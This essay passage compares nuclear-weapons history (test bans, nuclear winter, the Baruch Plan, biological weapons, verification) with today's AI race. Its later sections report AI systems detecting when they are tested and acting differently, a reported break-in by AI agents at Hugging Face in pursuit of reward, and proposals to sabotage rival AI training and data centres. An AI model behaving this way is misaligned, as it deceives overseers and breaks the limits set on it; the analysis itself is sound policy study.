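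| Country | Above ground or under water, before the treaty | Underground, before the treaty | Underground, after the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 115 | 700 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 2 | 495 |

Neither country tested above ground again, but both tested more often. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year between 1945 and the treaty, and about 24 a year from then until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet average rose slightly, from about 16 a year to about 18. Underground testing limited the size of the explosions, but by then the military mostly wanted warheads small and light enough for missiles. The laboratories developed these through underground tests for almost 30 years.

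The treaty was still a considerable achievement for public health. By 1963 the three countries had exploded roughly 400 megatons above ground, which by Sakharov's estimate would eventually claim about four million victims. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but their tests added less than a tenth to that total.

As a limit on fallout, the treaty passes all three tests. The 1962 figures show that the signatories could have continued testing. The treaty's preamble names ending radioactive contamination as an aim. Other motives helped, including the desire for better relations after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and for an obstacle to new nuclear powers. But these motives don't explain why the ban covered the tests that spread fallout and left out the rest, although the dispute over verification partly does. The National Security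 Archive traces the protests that led to the treaty back to Bravo.

Adamsky and Smirnov reject the popular theory that the Tsar Bomba forced the two sides to sign the treaty, because negotiations took nearly two more years, but they think the bomb may have helped indirectly. The treaty barely counts as restraint on weapons, since both governments had a substitute for the method of testing they gave up.

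### A harm that nobody has observed

Nuclear winter is a cooling of the Earth's climate after a nuclear war. The bombs would set fire to cities, and if the fires were hot enough, their smoke would rise into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Rain washes smoke out of the lower air within days or weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years and block sunlight. Harvests would then fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Like atmospheric ignition, nuclear winter is therefore a shared danger.

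Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed calculation of nuclear winter in *Science* in December 1983. They estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower temperatures in the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons might be enough if the targets were cities. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans, and found much milder cooling. They thought "autumn" described it better than "winter".

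The dispute has since shifted from how the climate would respond to how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes recent climate models that show abrupt cooling in both hemispheres, beginning within weeks and reaching its worst two or three years after the war. But these models have to assume an amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and concluded that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the area they had modelled contained too little flammable material.

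The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Its committee traced the chain of causes from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found large uncertainties at almost every step, which accumulate along the chain. Scientists are unsure how much burnable material a modern city contains, whether rubble burns like a standing building, how high the smoke would rise, or how much of it rain would remove on the way up. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how far temperatures would fall.

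The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming that wars would involve tens of thousands of warheads, more than now exist, or that countries would use all their weapons, when about half is more likely. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. At the launch, the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The advice is sensible for improving the models, but it is not evidence that extreme cases are unlikely. Four months later, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided.

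### Did nuclear winter reduce the arsenals?

The best evidence that the idea of nuclear winter influenced leaders comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said in a 2000 interview that models of it had been a great stimulus to act. Ronald Reagan mentioned the idea in a newspaper interview in February 1985. He said scientists were warning of a war that nobody could win because it would ruin the Earth, and he compared the effects to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in 1815. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025.

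Both statements are weaker evidence than they appear. Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade after the decisions, when it was flattering to have acted out of concern for life on Earth. Reagan's remark passes the second test, but he had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, before the study came out. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for that plan and for deterrence, so the same fear could be used to justify more weapons research as easily as less.

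The agreed limits provide a better check. Sagan had argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level at which a nuclear winter might begin, very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. If fear of nuclear winter had driven the reductions, the negotiators would probably have aimed for something near that range. The 1991 treaty allowed each country 6,000 long-range warheads. The failing Soviet economy and the end of the Cold War would be enough to explain reductions of about that size. The claim therefore fails the third test, although the fear may have made two leaders who already disliked nuclear weapons somewhat keener to negotiate.

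Interest in nuclear winter also faded. According to defensehub's summary, *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that American security officials neglect the subject and may be leaving the worst consequences of a war out of their plans.

Fallout did change what governments did more than nuclear winter has, but its visibility may not be the main reason. To stop spreading fallout, the superpowers only had to move their tests underground, whereas removing the danger of nuclear winter would have meant giving up most of the weapons they relied on to deter each other. A fair comparison would need a visible harm that was hard to prevent, or a predicted one that was easy to prevent. The barges of 1954 are a small example of the second kind. The organisers of the Castle tests used them to reduce a fallout danger that was still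 only a forecast, but rejected an airdrop, which would have been more effective, because they would have lost their data.

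## Restraint that depends on checking the rival

The governments that banned atmospheric tests in 1963 could check on one another from their own territory, because a large explosion in the air leaves debris that drifts across borders. Conditional restraint of this kind depends on verification that reveals cheating while there is still time to respond.

Anyone designing a check has to decide what to count, who will count it and how much warning the check should give. Inspectors can count explosions, missiles, factories or tons of ore. They may work for an international body or for the rival, and they may not need to enter the country.

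Warning time is the time between discovering a violation and facing the weapon it produces. Suppose two countries could each build a bomb within 12 months of breaking an agreement. If one starts and the other finds out at once, both will have bombs at about the same time. If the other takes nine months to find out, it has only three months' warning, and the cheater will have the only bomb for nine months. How much that matters depends on what other defenses the second country has.

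### A plan to own the mines

The first proposals for international control came before the first bomb. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he mostly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. By January 1946, the idea was respectable enough for the State Department to set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who worked out its plan.

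The consultants first tried to design a system of inspections but concluded that inspections alone could not work, for reasons given in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge its owners' intentions. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that capable people would want such a dreary job. They also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and fail to recognise unfamiliar methods. And a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong incentive to cheat too.

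The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. This would have made violations much easier to recognise. In a passage on Atomic Archive, the consultants pointed out that if only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is itself a danger signal. If governments may also mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out where the ore from each mine is going. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could respond by seizing the plants on theirs.

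The consultants expected the Authority to supply power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such material is impossible, though people at the time believed in it. The licensed power stations would therefore have needed closer monitoring than the plan assumed.

### Who would disarm first

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added swift penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the original plan had deliberately omitted any mention of enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of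 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty banning atomic weapons. It would have required countries to destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand).

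| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | A survey of uranium and thorium supplies | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once the control system works | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Managed by the Authority | Left in national hands |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |

Each side wanted the other to take the first step that would be hard to reverse. The Americans feared that they would destroy their bombs while the Soviet Union went on building one in secret. The Soviet government objected that under Baruch's plan it would have to reveal its uranium and its factories while the United States continued to make bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, agreed, saying that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of Soviet scientific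 progress and of Soviet uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before he decided whether to continue negotiating.

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had already addressed the American side of this problem in a section reproduced by Atomic Archive. They wrote that the United States would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down at any point during the transition, because the bomb plants would still be on its soil. This was meant to reassure Americans, but it must have worried any Soviet official who read it.

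Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, probably the issue that mattered least. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council could neither force them to fight nor stop them.

The Soviet position moved slightly that autumn. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose any verification. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, Stalin told an American journalist later that month that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The proposal did not settle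 who would disarm first.

On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and a Soviet veto there was enough to stop it.

### Could the plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin's attitude is the clearest. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and 40 years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The recollection is late, but it is consistent with what Stalin did.

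American support was also weaker than the plan suggests. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the army was shrinking and could not have defended Europe without it. They also expected to stay ahead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Groves called the comparison between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation" and thought the Soviets lacked good uranium. Most policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead. Scientists and much of the public feared an arms race, but the people who would have had to give up the weapon feared it much less. Stalin does not seem to have feared one much either.

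Zaidi and Dafoe's third cause is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack, which would have been a problem even if both governments had been willing. This fear was realistic in 1946. American planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and a survey of Soviet uranium mines and plants would have given them much of the information they lacked. Over the next few years, several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed attacking or threatening the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

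Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They are probably right about the 1946 plans, which depended on access to mines and factories. The problem is much smaller when countries can detect the forbidden act from abroad, as they could have detected a large explosion under the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949.

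Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that control might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945, if the two countries had been equally strong, or if their leaders had been far more worried about an arms race. Nobody can test these possibilities, and they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. But neither country paused its bomb programme during the talks. Fear of an arms race had led the United States to offer restraint, on terms that let it keep making bombs until the control system worked.

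### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States had a working programme and a stock of weapons, which it destroyed over the next few years. One reason Nixon gave at the time was that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. An epidemic can spread back to the country that began it, so he was acting partly out of fear of a shared danger.

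But the United States also gave up little by this decision. Germs are awkward weapons because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. These reasons might well have been enough without the fear of epidemics. They also explain why Nixon could act alone, since he did not think the United States needed biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

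The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Baruch had refused to accept that arrangement for the atomic bomb.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. *Are you really in a race?* calls this the largest biological weapons programme in history. It says the Soviets thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat too.

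Some of the people involved seem to have believed this. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he had been convinced the Americans had a secret programme until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found none. He wrote this after defecting to the United States, so he had reason to present himself as misled rather than cynical. His account is also weak evidence of what the leaders who ordered the expansion believed in the early 1970s. They may simply have wanted a weapon their rival had given up.

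Nixon could not easily prove that the United States had stopped making biological weapons. Vaccine laboratories need many of the same microbes and machines as weapons laboratories, and the United States openly continued its defensive research. Without inspections, a suspicious Soviet official could see the announcement as a trick, much as Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen an American promise not to build the hydrogen bomb.

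The lack of inspections also protected Soviet cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right under the convention to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Despite its suspicions, the United States did not rebuild its own arsenal, because its restraint had never depended on the Soviet Union's.

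Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said inspectors would expose military and commercial secrets and still fail to catch a determined cheat. The consultants of 1946 had made similar complaints about inspecting uranium plants.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, has dismantled all of them. Datasets of nuclear weapons programmes usually separate countries that explored the idea, seriously pursued it or succeeded. There are about 30 in total, depending on how much research counts as a programme. So for every country that built a bomb, about two others considered it or tried and then stopped.

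That looks like a great deal of restraint, but the datasets can't show how often fear was the reason for it. They mostly record things such as wars, rivals, allies and wealth, not whether a leader was afraid of what the weapon might do. The histories of individual countries usually suggest other motives.

Sweden began research on a bomb soon after the Second World War, and by the late 1950s its armed forces wanted nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. The government kept putting off the decision, then gave up the option in 1968 when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Many officers had turned against the bomb by then because it would have taken money from aircraft and ships. Swedish leaders also thought the United States would probably help them in a war, although Sweden was officially neutral.

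Fear did play some part in Sweden. Opponents of the bomb, including many women in the governing Social Democratic party, argued that a small arsenal would make the country a target for Soviet nuclear weapons. They feared the use of nuclear weapons in war, and their argument applied particularly to a small country that could never match its enemy. It would have been much weaker in the United States or the Soviet Union.

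South Africa is a harder test of restraint because it had finished six bombs. F. W. de Klerk ordered the government to dismantle them after he became president in 1989. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. When he gave the order, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government wanted to escape its international isolation. Many people also suspect that white leaders did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. None of these motives depends on a fear that the weapons would cause a catastrophe. The decision is also poor evidence of what a government does while a rival is still dangerous, because the threat that the bombs were meant to counter had faded.

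South Africa had destroyed its bombs before any outsider saw them, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared production records with the remaining uranium. They found no sign that any was missing. The check required unusual cooperation from the government, which wanted to be believed.

South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programs mainly under American pressure, which worked because both relied on the United States for protection. Argentina and Brazil are more relevant to restraint that depends on checking the rival. These longtime rivals each had nuclear facilities that the other could not inspect. After years of gradually opening these to each other, they set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. By then both had returned to civilian rule, and they were not close to war. The inspections helped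 them stay out of an arms race that neither wanted very much.

### What rivals have managed to verify

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limits while they were still enemies. They mostly counted missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites could see, and avoided the factories and laboratories that had caused trouble in 1946. When they needed more detail, they sometimes found measurements that revealed little else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

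These treaties were also less risky to sign than the Baruch Plan would have been. By the late 1960s, each country had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed that, so a government that discovered cheating late could still have retaliated. In 1946, however, a single hidden bomb factory could have ended the American monopoly. Hatz summarises a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

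This security came from the arsenals that arms control was supposed to limit. Each side could accept imperfect verification because it kept thousands of warheads. As arsenals shrink, each hidden weapon matters more, so verification has to improve. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would need the most reliable inspections, which is partly why the proposals of 1946 were so demanding.

Even good checks can only show a government that its rival has broken an agreement. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 treaty with a new missile, and withdrew in 2019 after years of Russian denials. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

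## How far the nuclear cases carry over to AI

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want a lesson from history, either about how rivals behave or about how to control them. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons, reports the common objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop much of it, and that it is harder to detect than a missile. She replies that differences can also be informative, for example by showing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but it gives less support to the prediction that AI developers will carry on despite the danger because the bomb's makers did. That prediction holds only if the two situations are alike in the respects that shaped the nuclear decisions.

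| | Nuclear weapons, 1942–63 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone calculate the danger? | Yes for ignition, roughly for fallout | Not yet |
| Is there one decisive act? | A test explosion | Usually many small steps |
| Who decides? | Governments | Mostly companies |
| How long does a lead last? | Four years for the atomic bomb, three for the hydrogen bomb | Months at present; disputed for superintelligence |
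| What can a rival count? | Explosions, missiles, uranium | Chips and data centres, but not ideas or copied software |

### A dispute about ignition

In 2026 a researcher at OpenAI commented on "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development. The researcher thought American companies could coordinate without much trouble, and worried more about an arms race with China. The researcher wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists had tested the bomb even though they had thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere, and that people competing with a foreign rival might take "terribly excessive safety risks" with AI too.

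A critic replied that Teller had warned the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues calculated that it could not and went ahead with the test without serious doubt.

The critic is right about Trinity. The bomb heated less than a hundred-millionth of the air needed to ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe had concluded before the test that ignition was not possible. But the critic relies mostly on the report that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote a year after the explosion, which is poor evidence of what people believed in 1942. That summer, Compton and Oppenheimer chose to continue before they knew whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because they feared a German bomb. The OpenAI researcher is therefore partly right about the decision to continue, but wrong about the decision to test and about the gas, which was nitrogen.

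The worry about AI doesn't depend on this example. The Castle tests of 1954 support that worry better, because their organisers rejected a much cleaner method, partly to protect their measurements.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the ignition story for the opposite purpose, presenting Compton's limit of three in a million as a model of prudence. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control. Their history is unreliable. They date the fear to after Germany's defeat, three years too late, and say that calculations put the risk below Compton's limit, although no such calculation survives. Their advice to keep the risk from AI near three in a million could still be sound, but following it would require a way to estimate that risk.

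### Estimating the danger from AI

The Los Alamos physicists could overestimate the danger wherever they were unsure and still show that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, because the heated air would cool. Nobody can yet give a similar worst-case argument that a superintelligence would be safe.

Much of the difficulty concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its designers or users intend. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour later. Frontier systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result. Physicists studying nitrogen nuclei did not face this problem, because the nuclei collide in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them.

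Some AI failures are already visible. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They treat it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. In this respect the danger resembles fallout more than ignition, because people can observe some harm before the worst happens. But Sakharov could multiply megatons by an estimated number of victims per megaton, while nobody has a similar rule for converting a break-in into a probability of extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review in which the researcher Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

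Uncertainty about where disaster would begin also makes restraint harder to agree on, as Barrett and Dannenberg found in experiments with players. When several developers can each act alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go first.

### Many steps and many companies

The Trinity test was a single event at a set time and place, and one order could have stopped it, whereas an AI company trains a system, uses it internally, releases it and starts on the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a catastrophe could happen at any stage, including long after someone has built a first AGI that seemed safe.

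The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a simple model of safe AI development. A developer's "safety range" is the level of capability it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier. Tests may show that the frontier is about to overtake the range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. Racing makes stopping harder and leaves less time for research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

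Gradual AI development offers more chances to stop than a single nuclear test. But each step seems to add little danger, just as one more atmospheric test seemed to add little fallout. So a company can want the whole industry to slow down and still want to release its own next model.

AI development might yet reach a moment like Trinity. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with the copies designing their own successors. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade's worth would take a year. They think that with current safeguards, humans would probably lose control of such a process and may get only one chance. Deciding to start it would be the nearest equivalent to deciding to test the first bomb, except that nobody could calculate the risk of catastrophe beforehand.

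Governments decided whether to build and test nuclear weapons, whereas companies make most of the corresponding decisions about AI. This should make restraint easier within one country, because a government can impose the same rule on all its companies, while nobody could impose one on both Truman and Stalin. But a government's rules don't bind a foreign rival, and companies can cite that rival when they oppose regulation.

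A government could also take over. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order required the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for scientists to use AI in research. The mission's stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, so it is a much weaker commitment than the commission wanted.

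### Is the United States racing China?

How far the nuclear cases carry over to AI depends on what the two countries are racing for. They plainly compete to build better AI products, chips and weapons, but it is much less clear that both are racing to superintelligence. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the story of a race from an actual race, and warned that either could encourage people to neglect safety. They also thought the story reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership in AI.

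ÓhÉigeartaigh and several colleagues have since traced who promotes the story in the United States, and one of them summarises the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American alarm began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

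AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story of a race with China a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Firms that benefit from the story may still be right, and the Transformer article accepts that some people who tell it sincerely believe it. Whether it is true depends on what China is doing.

The public evidence suggests that China was not racing to AGI, at least until recently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country was racing in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. A country that expected AGI to decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its best models be given away. On China, they quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's finding that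 neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the idea that it is racing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they also cite a news report from a year earlier that people in China were starting to talk about it.

American policy has not fit an all-out race either. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, whereas no American official would have sold uranium to Germany in 1943. President Trump nevertheless talks as if the race were real, writing in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

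Public comparisons generally put the best Chinese models months, rather than years, behind the best American ones. This is better information than Americans had during the missile gap, because anyone can test a model that a company has released. But a small gap does not show that China is trying to build superintelligence first. A company without any such plan can stay a few months behind by training its models on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Testing published models also cannot rule out a secret project, such as the one the Soviet Union hid behind Biopreparat.

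A perceived race can also become a real one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy after 2021 as combining two goals, helping American companies reach AGI and slowing China down. The second goal led to broad export controls on chips in October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses provoke each other. Fuchs's report on the Super similarly spurred the Soviet programme in 1948.

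The most defensible answer is that American companies are racing one another and the two countries are competing over AI, but that a race between those countries to superintelligence has so far been mainly an American perception. That could change quickly, and outsiders might not notice.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought the free world's survival depended on building it before China did. He took the danger of losing control seriously and argued that a large lead would make that danger easier to manage. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could give up part of its lead at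 the most dangerous time to do more work on alignment, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan that year. As Transformer describes it, allied countries would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if those countries became liberal democracies, and otherwise confront them with superior military power.

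Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but give two arguments that its supporters could use. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and may come to rely on them as assistants, so slower AI progress could also slow safety research. And if a safe AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would also delay those benefits.

Together these make a better case than the one that persuaded Truman in 1950, because they deal with the shared danger directly. Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives Aschenbrenner some support, since in it a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. But his plan works only if the leader does slow down, which may be very hard for a government that has spent years treating every delay as a defeat. The United States did not slow down in 1961 after learning how far ahead it was in missiles.

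Transformer also reports that Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That gives him a financial interest in the race, though a sincere believer might have made the same investments.

### Would the winner stay ahead?

The case for racing depends heavily on how much the winner gains. Its supporters expect AGI to bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". The atomic bomb did not give the United States that advantage. The country held a monopoly on the bomb for four years but could not even make Stalin accept the Baruch Plan.

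Supporters can answer that a superintelligence would speed up the invention of every other weapon. If research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. The leader might then learn to find enemy submarines or shoot down every incoming missile, and its rivals could no longer deter it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the leader in AI could dominate its rivals. An AI system might let its owner dominate countries that are 15 levels of capability behind, but not those only one level behind. A rival may also steal the leading system. Observers generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a company would need a 5 to keep out the most determined governments. Los Alamos had much better security and still had at least four spies. New weapon designs also have to be manufactured, and factories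 may not speed up as much as research does. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

These doubts carry less weight if AI improves itself very quickly, because the leader could then pull far ahead before anyone copied or sabotaged its work. But the same speed would make it harder for anyone, including the leader, to control the AI. Slower progress would be easier to manage, but rivals could probably keep up. Winning would be both decisive and safe only in a fairly narrow set of cases, and supporters of racing have not shown that these are likely.

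Alignment would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several catastrophes that could happen even if an AI does exactly what its owner wants, such as a small group using it to seize power or a rival starting a war to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States. They also complain that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

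The argument against racing is weaker when the rival is determined to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the case of a rival that is certain to race because they consider it unrealistic. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, the United States faced something fairly close to that case in 1950. Their argument is more convincing for China today, since the evidence that China is racing is weak and American behaviour may affect its choice.

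Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could publish what they learn about alignment without needing an agreement. Each has a reason to do so, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But Jeffrey Ding, whose research Hatz describes, found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Safety research can also encourage racing if it only makes recklessness less dangerous.

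### Deterrence by sabotage

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Within a few months he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. It argues that the most ambitious way of trying to win, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, would fail because China would not wait for it to finish. Satellites could easily find the site, many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and missiles could destroy the data centres. Building them underground would take three to five times as long.

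They propose relying on this vulnerability. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI, so none tries. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a system, hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it only as a last resort. They believe the great powers are already in this position and only need to recognise it.

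Unlike a pledge, the threat of sabotage gives a country a selfish reason not to race, even if that country does not fear losing control of its AI. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Cold War deterrence threatened retaliation for a nuclear attack, an event nobody could have missed. Sabotage would have to punish research, so a government would need to know how far its rival had got and how much further was too far.

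RAND researchers were among the early critics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr among works explaining why such an arrangement might be unstable. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on a second RAND paper, on preventive attacks, say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

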